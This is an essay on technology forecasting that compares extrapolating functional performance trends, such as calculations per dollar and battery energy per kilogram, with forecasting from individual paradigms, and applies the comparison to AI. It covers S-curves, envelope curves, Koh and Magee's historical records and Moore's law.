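# Forecasting AI by what it can do rather than by how it works

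## Functions, technologies and S-curves

Technology forecasting means estimating how well machines and methods will perform at a future date. Some forecasters study how one device works and estimate how far its makers can improve it. Others choose a task that people need done, such as arithmetic, track how well or how cheaply it has been done over the years, and extend that trend without predicting which device will do it. Forecasters use both approaches for artificial intelligence (AI). They can estimate how much the present kind of language model will improve, or how long and difficult a task software of any kind will be able to finish.

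Computing around 1950 shows how much the two approaches can differ. The fastest computers ran on vacuum tubes, glass bulbs that switch an electric current. ENIAC, built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945, had almost 18,000 of them, and one failed every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum. A forecaster of vacuum tubes would have asked how long a tube could last, how small it could get and how many a machine could hold before the failures became unmanageable. *Popular Mechanics* forecast in these terms in 1949, when it compared ENIAC's 18,000 tubes and 30 tons with a future machine that would have perhaps 1,000 tubes and weigh a ton and a half (reprinted by the Centre for Computing History as *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons*). Computers did shrink, but engineers were soon building them from transistors, and by the mid-1960s the number of tubes in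 a new computer was no longer worth predicting.

A forecaster of calculations per dollar would have followed a different series. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 computing devices and estimated the cost of a fixed amount of calculation, about as much as a person does by hand in 278 hours. In 2006 dollars, that calculation cost about $26 on the median machine of the 1940s, about three cents in the 1960s and less than a tenth of a cent in the 1970s. Over those decades, transistors replaced vacuum tubes and the first microprocessors appeared.

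Even so, the forecast would not have been easy in 1950. Nordhaus dates the start of the rapid decline in cost to about 1944, so a forecaster in 1950 had perhaps six years of the new trend to work from. Between the late nineteenth century and the years 1900–39, the cost had fallen by only about 1% a year. But a question asked in 1950 about calculations per dollar still made sense in 1970, which is a more modest advantage.

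The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made a forecast of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described an "imitation game", in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person by their answers. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Manchester computer of the day stored about 165,000 digits, so Turing was predicting a 6,000-fold increase, and he named no device that would make this possible. Storage grew roughly as he predicted. The median machine in Nordhaus's data held about half a billion bits in the 1990s and 16 billion in 2000–06. However, no program of 2000 came near the standard he set for the imitation game. Both predictions still made sense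 after fifty years because neither depended on a particular device, although one was wrong.

### Functions and paradigms

A *function* is what a technology does for its user, regardless of how it does it. Storing information is a function, and so is winning at chess. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) used three broad functions: storage, transportation and transformation. It applied them first to information and then to energy. A *paradigm* is a family of devices or methods that share one working principle. The Harvard Mark I, a computer of the 1940s, added numbers with mechanical switches, and ENIAC performed the same function with a new paradigm, vacuum tubes. The Mark I managed fewer than four additions a second and ENIAC managed 5,000, according to National Geographic's *How supercomputers paved the way for laptops and chatbots*.

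One can compare the two machines only because additions per second means the same thing for both. A *functional performance metric*, such as calculations per second per dollar, measures how well a technology performs a function per unit of some input. Tube lifetime does not qualify, because the Mark I had no vacuum tubes. Choosing the metric still takes judgement about which calculations count, and the calculations that people want from a computer have changed a great deal since ENIAC.

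### S-curves, envelopes and performance curves

Forecasters who follow one paradigm usually expect its performance to trace an *S-curve*: a slow start, a stretch of fast growth, then a levelling off. The commonest formula for it is the logistic,

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where P(t) is performance at time t. The formula has three parameters. L is the ceiling that performance approaches and never passes. The growth rate k sets how steep the climb is. The midpoint t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half of L, and growth in absolute terms is fastest there. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of methods for extending trends, found S-curves of one form or another to be the most common type of growth curve in the studies they examined.

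The ceiling is the parameter that matters most to a forecaster, but early data reveal very little about it. On a logistic curve, performance P with a ceiling L grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − P/L). At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. Suppose one technology has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, another has a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint a little after year 19, and k is 0.5 a year for both. In year 4 the first stands at 4.7 and the second at 5.0. Ordinary measurement error would hide that difference, though the second technology will eventually perform a hundred times better than the first.

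Early estimates of an S-curve's ceiling also tend to be too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in the doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, fitted formulas to the early parts of simulated S-curves with known ceilings. Standard fitting underestimated the ceilings, and the bias could persist even with 30% of the curve in view. The estimate also depends on the formula. The logistic curve slows down in a mirror image of the way it sped up, while alternatives such as the Gompertz curve do not, and formulas that fit past data similarly well can give very different ceilings. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities, and that careless use makes messy, contested processes seem inevitable. Both works are about the spread of technologies, but the difficulty of finding a ceiling early is mathematical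 and applies equally to performance.

An *envelope curve* traces the best performance available at each date, whichever paradigm supplies it. For calculation, the early electronic part of the envelope came from tubes, and later parts came from transistors and then microprocessors. A new paradigm doesn't affect the envelope until it outperforms the older ones. The envelope can keep rising after each S-curve beneath it has flattened, provided that a better successor arrives in time.

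*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses the broader term *performance curve* for a plot of any performance measure, such as cost, against any measure of experience, such as the number of units produced so far. Other writers call these experience curves or learning curves. Many forecasters also plot performance against time. When the horizontal axis is production, the usual formula is a power law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A typical value is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. When the axis is time, the usual formula is exponential growth, often called a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year.

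Neither formula has a ceiling, which is the main mathematical difference between forecasting from a performance curve and forecasting from an S-curve. However, a performance curve may describe one paradigm or several. The examples in McNerney and colleagues include photovoltaic cells and transistors, each a single technology. A long straight record for transistors is good evidence that transistors improve steadily, but much weaker evidence about what happens when something replaces them.

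### Performance and adoption

Much of the talk about S-curves concerns how many people use a technology rather than how well it performs. Adoption levels off because the supply of new users runs out, while performance, if it levels off, does so because engineers run into a bottleneck or a physical limit. The S-curve is well documented for adoption. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their adoption curves were remarkably alike in shape. That finding does not directly support the idea that performance follows an S-curve too.

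Nordhaus's history of calculating machines shows that sales can be a poor measure of technical progress. Manufacturers made about 6,700 mechanical calculators in the 1890s and about 780,000 in the 1910s, but the computing power of the median device less than tripled between the late nineteenth century and the years 1900–39. In the 1940s, the median rose to more than ninety times its pre-war level, although only a handful of electronic computers existed.

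The confusion appears in the research literature. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting with neural networks, draws the S-curve with a "technology-performance indicator" on the vertical axis, but its examples of such an indicator are the adoption rate and the number of news articles about the technology. Tsai and colleagues excluded studies of adoption from their review, but several of the 25 remaining studies forecast counts of patents or research papers, which measure how active a field is and only indirectly how good its products are. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) treats performance in a separate framework, as exponential growth at a rate that varies from 3.1% to 65% a year depending on the technology.

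Tankwa points out that adoption data need careful reading because the stock in use, annual additions and market share are different series. When the stock follows an S-curve, annual additions rise and then fall, so a reader who mistakes additions for the stock will see saturation as a collapse. A slowdown in the number of new AI users would therefore be very weak evidence of what the systems can do.

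### Paradigms within paradigms

The definition of a paradigm leaves open how broad the shared working principle has to be, so the number of paradigms depends on how technologies are grouped. Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages, with six changes of paradigm between them: manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. A microprocessor consists of many transistors on one chip, so a historian who grouped machines by their switching element would merge the last two stages. A historian who considered only whether the switches move would count three stages (calculation by hand, by moving parts and by electronics) and therefore two changes of paradigm.

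AI has the same layered structure, and describing it takes some vocabulary. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes little by little to improve the outputs. *Deep learning* is the use of neural networks with many layers. A *large language model* is a deep network trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions or write code. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations used in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a program makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. A *benchmark*, as in Nordhaus's data on computers,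 is a well-defined set of tasks used to score different systems.

Language models are a form of deep learning, which is one way of using neural networks, and nearly all neural networks run on digital computers. Reinforcement learning does not belong to any one of these layers, because it is a training method that works with many kinds of program. Reasoning models were a new paradigm if systems are classified by training method, but not if they are classified by type, since they were language models that had gone through an extra stage of training. A future system that learned from video and robot experience, with no text, would be a new paradigm to someone forecasting language models but not to someone forecasting deep learning.

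How finely we divide technologies into paradigms changes the evidence. Fine divisions produce many apparent cases of a trend surviving a change of paradigm, though some of those changes may have been minor. Coarse divisions produce few cases, perhaps too few to support a rule. Forecasters may also be tempted to choose the level of division after seeing the result. Someone who predicted that language models would level off can call any later advance a new paradigm, and someone who predicted continued progress can call it the same one. A fair test therefore requires choosing the level beforehand.

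### The two claims

The case for forecasting AI by function rests partly on a descriptive claim, that trends in how well a function is performed persist when the paradigm behind them changes. Koh and Magee put forward a strong version of this claim. In their records for energy, as in their earlier ones for information, they found roughly exponential improvement, no clear levelling off, and no sudden jumps in capability "even with large technology displacement". A trend that stopped because no successor technology arrived in time would count against the claim, as would a trend whose pace changed sharply when a successor did arrive.

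The practical claim is that AI forecasts should therefore follow capability at tasks and give little weight to when language models will reach their limits. The historical trends alone don't establish this. Trends in calculation and energy storage might persist as Koh and Magee describe, and the advice could still be bad for AI if no measure of AI capability stays comparable from one method to the next, or if people who understand the technology can see a slowdown coming before it shows in the scores. The advice could also be sound even if the descriptive claim is only partly true, because extrapolating a trend that sometimes breaks may still be more accurate than relying on specialists' forecasts.

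## How a trend can outlast the technologies behind it

Koh and Magee found trends that continued as one technology replaced another, even though each technology had its own limits. The usual explanation is the envelope curve. Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to technology forecasting in the 1960s and published *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* in 1969, was an early advocate of extending such curves into the future. In *Turning point* (2006), he described his reasoning as an argument from inertia: an economy changes course slowly, so past trends are more likely to continue than not.

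In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisers, Hetman describes an envelope as a single curve that touches the S-curves of all the successive systems that perform a function. Hetman thought the main advantage of extending this curve was that forecasters would not predict saturation just because one technology was near its limit. The method assumes that a better system takes over before the old one has exhausted its possibilities. Hetman expected the envelope itself to bend into an S-curve eventually. The report also complains that writers on the subject had been using the same examples for a decade.

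### A stack of logistic curves

A simple model shows what sets the slope of an envelope. Suppose that every paradigm follows a logistic curve with the same growth rate k, that each ceiling is r times the last, and that a new paradigm arrives every T years, so that the midpoints are T years apart. If we number the paradigms from zero, the performance of paradigm n is

Pₙ(t) = L₀rⁿ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀ − nT)))

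where L₀ and t₀ are the ceiling and midpoint of the first paradigm. Moving on by one paradigm and by T years leaves the exponent unchanged and multiplies the ceiling by r:

Pₙ₊₁(t + T) = r Pₙ(t)

Each curve is therefore a copy of the one before it, T years later and r times higher. The envelope E(t) is the highest of the curves at each date, so it repeats in the same way, with E(t + T) = rE(t). After m intervals it has grown by a factor of rᵐ in mT years, and its long-run growth rate is

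g = ln(rᵐ) / mT = ln(r) / T

If each ceiling is ten times the last and a new paradigm arrives every ten years, g is 0.23, so performance grows by about 26% a year and doubles every three years.

The long-run growth rate does not depend on k, the growth rate of the individual paradigms. The model does need k to be larger than g, because otherwise each new paradigm would outperform the old one from the outset and there would be no takeover. But k affects how bumpy the envelope is. With k at 0.5, each successor takes the lead about five and a half years after the incumbent's midpoint, when the incumbent has reached 94% of its ceiling. Growth in the best available performance falls to 3% a year just before the takeover and jumps to 57% just after it. The envelope still stays within about a factor of two of a straight line on a logarithmic plot, a deviation that is hard to see when the plot covers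 several decades. With k at 1, the best performance barely moves for more than half of every decade, when it is above 90% of the incumbent's ceiling.

### One arrival ten years late

Now suppose that the first ceiling is 100, that its midpoint falls in year 0, and that k is 0.5. The third paradigm is due to reach its midpoint in year 20 but does so ten years late. If later paradigms build on it, they will be ten years late too. If they don't, the fourth arrives on schedule and the third is never the most capable paradigm.

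| Year | Best performance, all on time | Third paradigm late, later ones slip | Third paradigm late, later ones on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 993 | 993 |
| 25 | 9,241 | 999 | 7,586 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 40 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

When the later paradigms are delayed, the second one leads until about year 25.6 instead of year 15.5, and the best performance rises by only 6% over those ten extra years. A forecast made in year 15 by extending the trend would be too high by a factor of nine in year 25. Growth then returns to its old pace, but performance settles at a tenth of what the original trend would have given. Yet over a full century, this one delay would lower average growth only from about 26% to 23% a year, so a long record can look steady even if it contains a stall that would have made a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

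When the later paradigms don't depend on the missing one, the gap peaks at a factor of six around year 21, and performance returns to trend before year 26.

Many technologies in the history of engineering have depended on others. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes how Richard Trevithick failed to make a workable locomotive for mines because his engine was too heavy for wooden or brittle cast-iron rails. Railways became practical only with heavy rolled-iron rails, which John Birkinshaw developed in 1821. A delay in one industry can hold up successor technologies in another, and someone studying only locomotives might not see the cause.

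The trend can continue only if a successor exists. In petrol refining, successors seem to have run out. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol appeared in 1913, and according to Ayres, refiners had introduced three better ones by 1942, each improving fuel performance by 22% to 35%. Fuel performance did not improve further after that.

The successor also has to arrive in time, as it did in tyre cord, the fibre that reinforces tyres. Ayres takes this case from the management consultant Richard Foster. The first $60 million of research on rayon cord raised performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. By then nylon was better than rayon, and polyester was improving quickly behind it.

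For a trend to continue, a successor technology must also improve the same metric. Makers of digital cameras raised pixel counts exponentially for about a decade, until buyers had enough pixels and began to care about sensor speed and low-light performance. The Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* gives this example, treats such shifts as a way for progress to continue, and concludes that Moore's law "redefined" will never end. That conclusion is little use to a forecaster, because if the metric can change whenever the old one flattens, no result would count as the end of the trend.

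Finally, someone must pay for the successor. Concorde flew much faster than its rivals and lost money even with premium fares and large subsidies.

### What keeps successors coming

The model takes r and T as given, so it doesn't explain why the next ceiling should be ten times higher or why the wait should be ten years. Writers on technology have offered several explanations, which differ on what could end a trend.

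Koh's co-author Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, attributes smooth trends to accumulated knowledge. If F is a functional performance metric, his equation is

dF/dt = αF, which gives F(t) = F₀e^(α(t − t₀))

where F₀ is performance at the starting date t₀. Improvement is proportional to current performance because engineers build on what they already have: materials, measuring tools, design principles and the results of earlier attempts. This would explain something that the stack of S-curves leaves open, which is why ceilings should multiply. If each new ceiling were higher by a fixed amount, the envelope's percentage growth would decline steadily. A constant ratio is more plausible if most of what engineers learned from the old paradigm is still useful in the new one. It is less plausible if their knowledge was specific to the old device,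 such as how to make glass tubes that last.

Magee compares his equation with the logistic alternative, dF/dt = βF(L − F), where L is the ceiling. Fitted to the data that Gordon Moore had in 1965, the logistic gave a ceiling of less than 10,000 components on a chip. By 2008, chips had about a billion. The logistic failed badly here, but chips are famous because they kept improving, and early fits tend to put the ceiling too low anyway. Magee's equation is also incomplete, because it leaves unexplained what determines α. In the cases he had examined, the annual rate of improvement ranged from about 1% to 45%, and he called understanding these differences the point of most interest. He suggested, among other explanations, that technologies improve faster when engineers can develop and test the parts separately.

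Another explanation is rising effort. As a paradigm matures, each improvement costs more, so firms keep the trend going by spending more or by moving their money to a younger technology. In Ayres's refining data, the research behind the first cracking process cost $92,000, and successive new processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. Foster found many cases in which research on a young technology yielded 5 to 20 times as much as research on an established competitor near its limits. On this view, a trend is in danger when budgets can't grow any further, even if good ideas remain.

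Magee thinks progress mostly drives research spending, rather than the reverse, because better products bring in revenue that pays for research. He compares three industries that each spent between $125 million and $150 million on research in 1965. By 2004, chipmakers were spending $28 billion, turbine makers $9 billion and drug companies $51 billion, while performance had improved by about 35% a year for chips, 4% for turbines and less than 1% for drugs. Spending clearly doesn't explain why chips improved faster than drugs. But chipmakers' research budgets grew more than 200-fold, and the comparison doesn't show whether chips would have improved as quickly if those budgets had stayed at their 1965 level. Research spending may have been both a result of past progress and a condition of further progress.

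### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Moore himself came to favour a third explanation. In 1996 he called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company in the industry knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve. The sociologist Robert Merton used that term for a false belief that changes people's behaviour so that it comes true. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer widely credited with popularising the name "Moore's law" (Courtland, *Q&A*), went further and said that the law "is really about people's belief system, it's not a law of physics". The Technium's essay quotes both men. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise argues that the law was not inevitable, and credits hard work, ingenuity and market incentives.

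The chip industry also acted on its belief in the trend. From the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association published road maps to show suppliers what performance the industry would need and by when. In the model, a road map makes T regular, because thousands of engineers in different firms work to the same deadline. It can also shorten T. Moore recalled that once the industry recognised it was introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, companies moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. If the gain from each process stays the same, this raises the growth rate ln(r)/T by half.

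Magee calls it a fallacy to explain Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. His first reply is that the trend was older than the prophecy. Measured by function, computing had already improved by seven orders of magnitude, and Moore's forecast matched the previous fifty years of progress, though Moore probably didn't know this. Nordhaus's data support a weaker version of this reply, because they show very slow progress until about 1944. The fast trend had therefore run for about twenty years, not fifty, before Moore's 1965 article, which can't explain that earlier progress.

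Magee also points to more than 40 other long-running cases of exponential improvement that nobody had predicted. He doubts that believing a prediction can set the rate of improvement, and asks whether a 1965 prediction that batteries would improve by 35% a year would have given us a hand-sized electric-car battery with a 300-mile range by now.

The Technium adds examples of trends that ran for years before they had a name. Magnetic disk storage began improving exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone came up with "Kryder's law" to describe it. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves of the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall.

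These cases are good evidence that exponential trends can arise without a famous prediction, but they don't show that targets are unimportant. For more than three decades, IBM set the pace of improvement in disk density at about 25% a year, which kept its profit margins comfortable because it owned the patents. Around 1990, faster competitors pushed it to set a target of 60% a year, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. IBM's plans may have kept the early trend smooth, even though no outsider had named it. The lists of exponential trends are also selective. The Technium's essay acknowledges that most technical progress is not exponential, and gives the fuel economy of car engines and the hardness of steel as examples.

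Moore's law may also have been less regular than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) observes that scholars and journalists treat it as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and finds that its record doesn't match the praise for its accuracy. Some of the smoothness that these theories are meant to explain may come from how people have told the story.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Accumulated knowledge makes improvement possible, and a shared, funded timetable affects how quickly and steadily it happens. Expecting batteries to improve as fast as chips could not have made them do so, but a shared expectation probably did help chipmakers deliver each new manufacturing process on time.

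### How long the flat stretches last

The main objection to the envelope argument is that it can't predict how long the flat stretches between S-curves will last. T is an average of past waits, and the next wait need not be similar. Suppose new paradigms arrived at random, independently of one another, at an average of one per decade. About one wait in seven would then be longer than twenty years, and one in twenty longer than thirty. The long-run growth rate would still be ln(r)/T, but a forecaster could know that rate precisely and have very little idea of what the next ten years would bring. The same uncertainty applies to the wait for whatever follows large language models.

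Ayres himself had come close to this view by 1987. He described progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs that are not random because they depend on the laws of nature and the state of related technologies. He thought that experts often see a breakthrough coming, but that its exact timing is very hard to predict. His example of a hidden barrier was nuclear fusion. The hydrogen bomb followed so soon after the fission bomb that most scientists expected fusion reactors to be little harder to build than fission reactors. Then they discovered instabilities in the hot gas that no known magnetic container could control, and the expected date of a working power plant got later year by year.

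Defenders of extrapolation can reply that people who study the barriers are often wrong as well. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and made the same prediction in 1988. Moore expected the law to end when chip features reached 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. Listing the obstacles facing a known method is easier than imagining a way round them that nobody has invented yet. The waits for new methods may also be short compared with the period being forecast. The long trend in disk density, for instance, consists of many small, overlapping S-curves.

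A forecaster can often also check whether a successor is coming. In the worked example with k at 0.5, five years before the next paradigm takes over, it already performs about 15% as well as the incumbent and is improving by about 64% a year. Nylon and polyester, for example, were visible as challengers while rayon was slowing down. If the leading technology is slowing and no challenger is in sight, the forecaster has reason to expect a flat stretch. However, looking for challengers requires knowledge of particular technologies, which pure envelope extrapolation was meant to make unnecessary.

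By 2000 Ayres was complaining that too many people had written about envelope curves, when drawing a straight line on logarithmic paper takes no thought, and that forecasters had very little theory of breaks in trends. He proposed two warning signs of a break: a trend that is about to reach a natural limit, and two extrapolations that contradict each other. Moore had given an example of the first in 1975, when he extrapolated the growth in the size of silicon wafers and got a crystal nearly two metres across by 2000, whereas the industry reached 30 centimetres.

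The second sign is harder to use, as a panel of semiconductor executives showed in 1964. Looking about ten years ahead, one forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that 250,000 gates would fit on a wafer, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total, so at least one had to be wrong. Moore, who later recounted the episode, had thought 250,000 gates per wafer ridiculous, but the industry achieved it. The worst forecast was 750 million gates a year, which had impressed him at the time but turned out to be far too low. The contradiction came from underestimating growth and did not signal a break in the trend.

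Most of the gains in how efficiently the United States converts fuel into useful work had come before 1970, and in 2006 Ayres argued that inertia now favoured a further slowdown unless there was a scientific breakthrough or a radical change in policy. He concluded that US economic growth was almost certainly slowing and "could soon cease altogether". The country went into a deep recession within two years, but its output recovered and has since risen well above its 2006 level.

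## Measuring a function, and what a century of records shows

Koh and Magee's evidence that functional trends persist comes from historical records, the longest of which start in 1850. They published the information records in 2006 and the energy records in 2008. They had to decide what counts as a function and which machines to leave out, and those decisions affect how steady the trends look.

Koh and Magee classify technologies by what they act on (matter, energy or information) and what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control), which gives fifteen combinations. A blast furnace transforms matter, a battery stores energy and a telephone line transports information. They have studied six of these combinations: transforming, transporting and storing either information or energy. Transforming information means calculating, and transforming energy means changing its form,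 as an engine does when it turns the chemical energy of fuel into motion.

Their functional performance metrics divide output by an input that is usually scarce, such as volume, mass, time or money. The division matters because anyone can get more output by using more input. For example, two batteries store twice as much energy as one. Magee contrasts these ratios with simpler figures of merit, such as the speed of a transistor, which describe a component without showing what the user gives up to get it. Koh and Magee say their approach is not suited to short-term forecasts or to forecasts for a particular device. They accept this limitation, which matters to anyone who wants to know about the next three years, in return for a measure that stays meaningful for a century.

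### Transistors, clock speed, calculations and watts

The number of transistors on a chip is not a functional performance metric. A computer made of vacuum tubes has no chips, and users don't want transistors for their own sake. The count also understates how fast performance grew between 1982 and 2001, when Nordhaus found that computer performance rose 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate.

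Clock speed is a harder case. A computer's clock sets the pace at which it carries out operations, and the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) calls it the machine's "heart rate". Nordhaus gives a figure in cycles per second for every stage of computing, including 0.1 for a person with pencil and paper, so the measure does apply across paradigms. But users want finished work, and

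instructions per second = clock rate / cycles per instruction

Designers can improve performance without raising clock speed by getting more done in each cycle. From 1938 to 2006, computing power grew about 10% a year faster than clock speed. Anyone who used clock speed as a measure of computing in general would have been badly misled when it stopped rising in the 2000s.

Calculations per dollar is a proper functional metric, but someone has to define a calculation. Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines did nothing but add, so Nordhaus uses addition speed for them. For later machines he draws on several measures, one of which is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

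power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator is an estimate of how much information the machine delivers per operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For recent machines, Nordhaus uses suites of test programs, including chess, word processing and simulations of the forces inside atomic nuclei.

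Errors could build up when measures are joined this way, so Nordhaus checked the index by having a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a desktop computer. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. Measures agreed less well over short periods. Two commercial tests of the same 30 personal computers, over eleven months in 1998–99, gave improvement rates of 24% and 38% a year. The records are much more reliable for the total rise over a century than for the rate of improvement in any one year.

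Measuring performance per dollar also changes which machine holds the record. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer was far faster than any desktop computer of its day, but it cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell. A forecaster has to decide whether users care about the fastest calculation or the cheapest.

Watts per litre, the power an engine delivers for its size, can be measured for piston engines, gas turbines and electric motors. But these machines are less interchangeable than computers. A motor's volume doesn't include the battery or power station that supplies it, and a turbine built for an airliner is little use in a car. An envelope drawn over all of them therefore connects devices that mostly serve different customers.

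Watts per litre is still a better metric to extrapolate than efficiency, the share of energy that an engine turns into useful work. Steam engines and turbines went from less than 1% efficiency in 1700 to about 40% in 2000. Koh and Magee estimate that efficiency in converting fuel to motion grew 1.3% a year. At that rate, an efficiency of 40% would reach 100% in about seventy years, which thermodynamics rules out. Watts per litre presumably has a limit too, but the limit doesn't follow from the definition.

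### Fourteen records

The table gives Koh and Magee's estimates of annual growth for all fourteen of their metrics. They adjusted dollar figures for inflation and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, using only the best values reached in each period.

| Function | Metric | Period | Growth per year | Technologies holding the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Amount per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
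| | Amount per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% | The same |
| Transporting information | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| | Bandwidth per km of cable per dollar | 1850–2004 | 19.1% | The same |
| Transforming information | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |
| | Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% | The same |
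| Storing energy | Watt-hours per kg | 1884–2005 | 2.8% | Lead-acid to lithium batteries |
| | Watt-hours per litre | 1884–2004 | 3.7% | The same |
| | Watt-hours per dollar | 1950–2005 | 3.1% | Lead-acid batteries throughout |
| Transporting energy | Watts × km | 1889–2005 | 13.2% | Alternating-current lines, then high-voltage direct current |
| | Watts × km per dollar | 1889–2005 | 4.3% | The same |
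| Transforming energy | Watts per kg | 1881–2002 | 5.3% | Piston engines, then gas turbines |
| | Watts per litre | 1881–2002 | 4.6% | The same |
| | Watts per dollar | 1896–2002 | 6.4% | Apparently car engines throughout |

At these rates, calculation speed doubled about every two years and battery energy per kilogram about every twenty-five. In Koh and Magee's data, an exponential fits battery energy per kilogram much better than a straight line, accounting for 94% of the variation against 67%. People often mistake such slow exponential improvement for the lack of an exponential trend. The book *The Second Machine Age*, which MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) quotes, says that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are "essentially chemical devices, not digital ones". Batteries differ from chips in how fast they improve. Magee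 reckons that a specialist in batteries or turbines would need a career of about forty years to see as much change as Gordon Moore saw in under four years.

The battery record is a good example of persistence. Lead-acid batteries date from 1859, nickel-cadmium cells reached the market in 1949, and engineers invented lithium-ion cells in the 1980s. Lithium took the lead in energy per kilogram without any visible jump in the trend. Flywheels and capacitors were improving faster than batteries but had not caught up. The best flywheel stored 117 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 190 for the best battery, and capacitors stored about a hundredth as much as either. No newer battery had beaten lead-acid on energy per dollar by 2005, so this function had changed paradigm when measured by weight but not when measured by cost.

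Engine power per dollar is the only one of the fourteen metrics that clearly flattened, improving very little in the sixty years before 2002. Its average growth of 6.4% a year, the highest of the three engine metrics, comes mostly from the early decades and would have predicted the later ones poorly. Koh and Magee suspect that buyers and regulators had started to ask for other things that add to the cost, such as fuel economy, quieter running and cleaner exhaust. The stall also fits the explanation that a trend continues only when new technologies replace old ones, since no cheaper kind of engine displaced the car engine.

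In power transmission, by contrast, the trend did not hold when the technology changed. The 13.2% growth rate covers only electrical lines. Before them, factories moved power with ropes, belts and shafts, and Koh and Magee estimate that this mechanical transmission improved by only 0.7% a year. An electrical line could handle about a hundred times the power and distance of a mechanical one in 1890, and about a hundred million times by 2005. A forecast that extended the mechanical trend from 1880 would have been far too low. Koh and Magee concede in a footnote that the slope changed significantly when electricity arrived, and that capability may have jumped as well. Their fitted series starts in 1889, just too late to include this change, which is the largest paradigm change in the whole energy record.

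The metric also overstates the progress that followed. Watts times kilometres rises whenever a utility builds a bigger line, and bigger lines cost more. The growth rate per dollar is only a third as high, though Koh and Magee rate their cost estimates as unreliable.

Energy technologies improved more slowly than information technologies at every function, by a factor of six or seven for storage and transformation. Koh and Magee attribute this to information systems being easier to split into parts. An engineer can redesign one part of a low-power system without much effect on its neighbours, but at high power every part sheds heat and has to match the electrical or mechanical load of the next, so a change to one forces changes to the rest. This might also explain why progress rates varied so much between forms of energy. They admit that no single rate is typical of an energy function, which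 makes classifying technologies by function less useful for energy than for information.

Koh and Magee compared exponential growth only with growth along a straight line. Their good fits, with R² between 0.88 and 0.95 for the information series, are weaker evidence of a constant rate than they appear. If a metric's growth rate tripled exactly halfway through the record, a single exponential fitted to evenly spaced, error-free data would still give an R² of 0.94.

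### Testing for a constant rate

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested directly whether the growth rates had stayed constant. They took Koh and Magee's six information series and kept only the points that beat every earlier one. Each series then becomes a sequence of world records, so researchers need to track only the best machines, not every machine ever made.

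They then relaxed two assumptions in the original fits. Koh and Magee had treated each point's deviation from the trend as independent of the others. But if the best machine of 1950 is above the trend, the best machine of 1952 probably is too, since it inherits much of the design. Nagy and colleagues allowed deviations to be correlated, with the correlation fading as the points get further apart in time. They also replaced the exponential with a more flexible formula:

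y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β act as an intercept and slope, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when it is negative.

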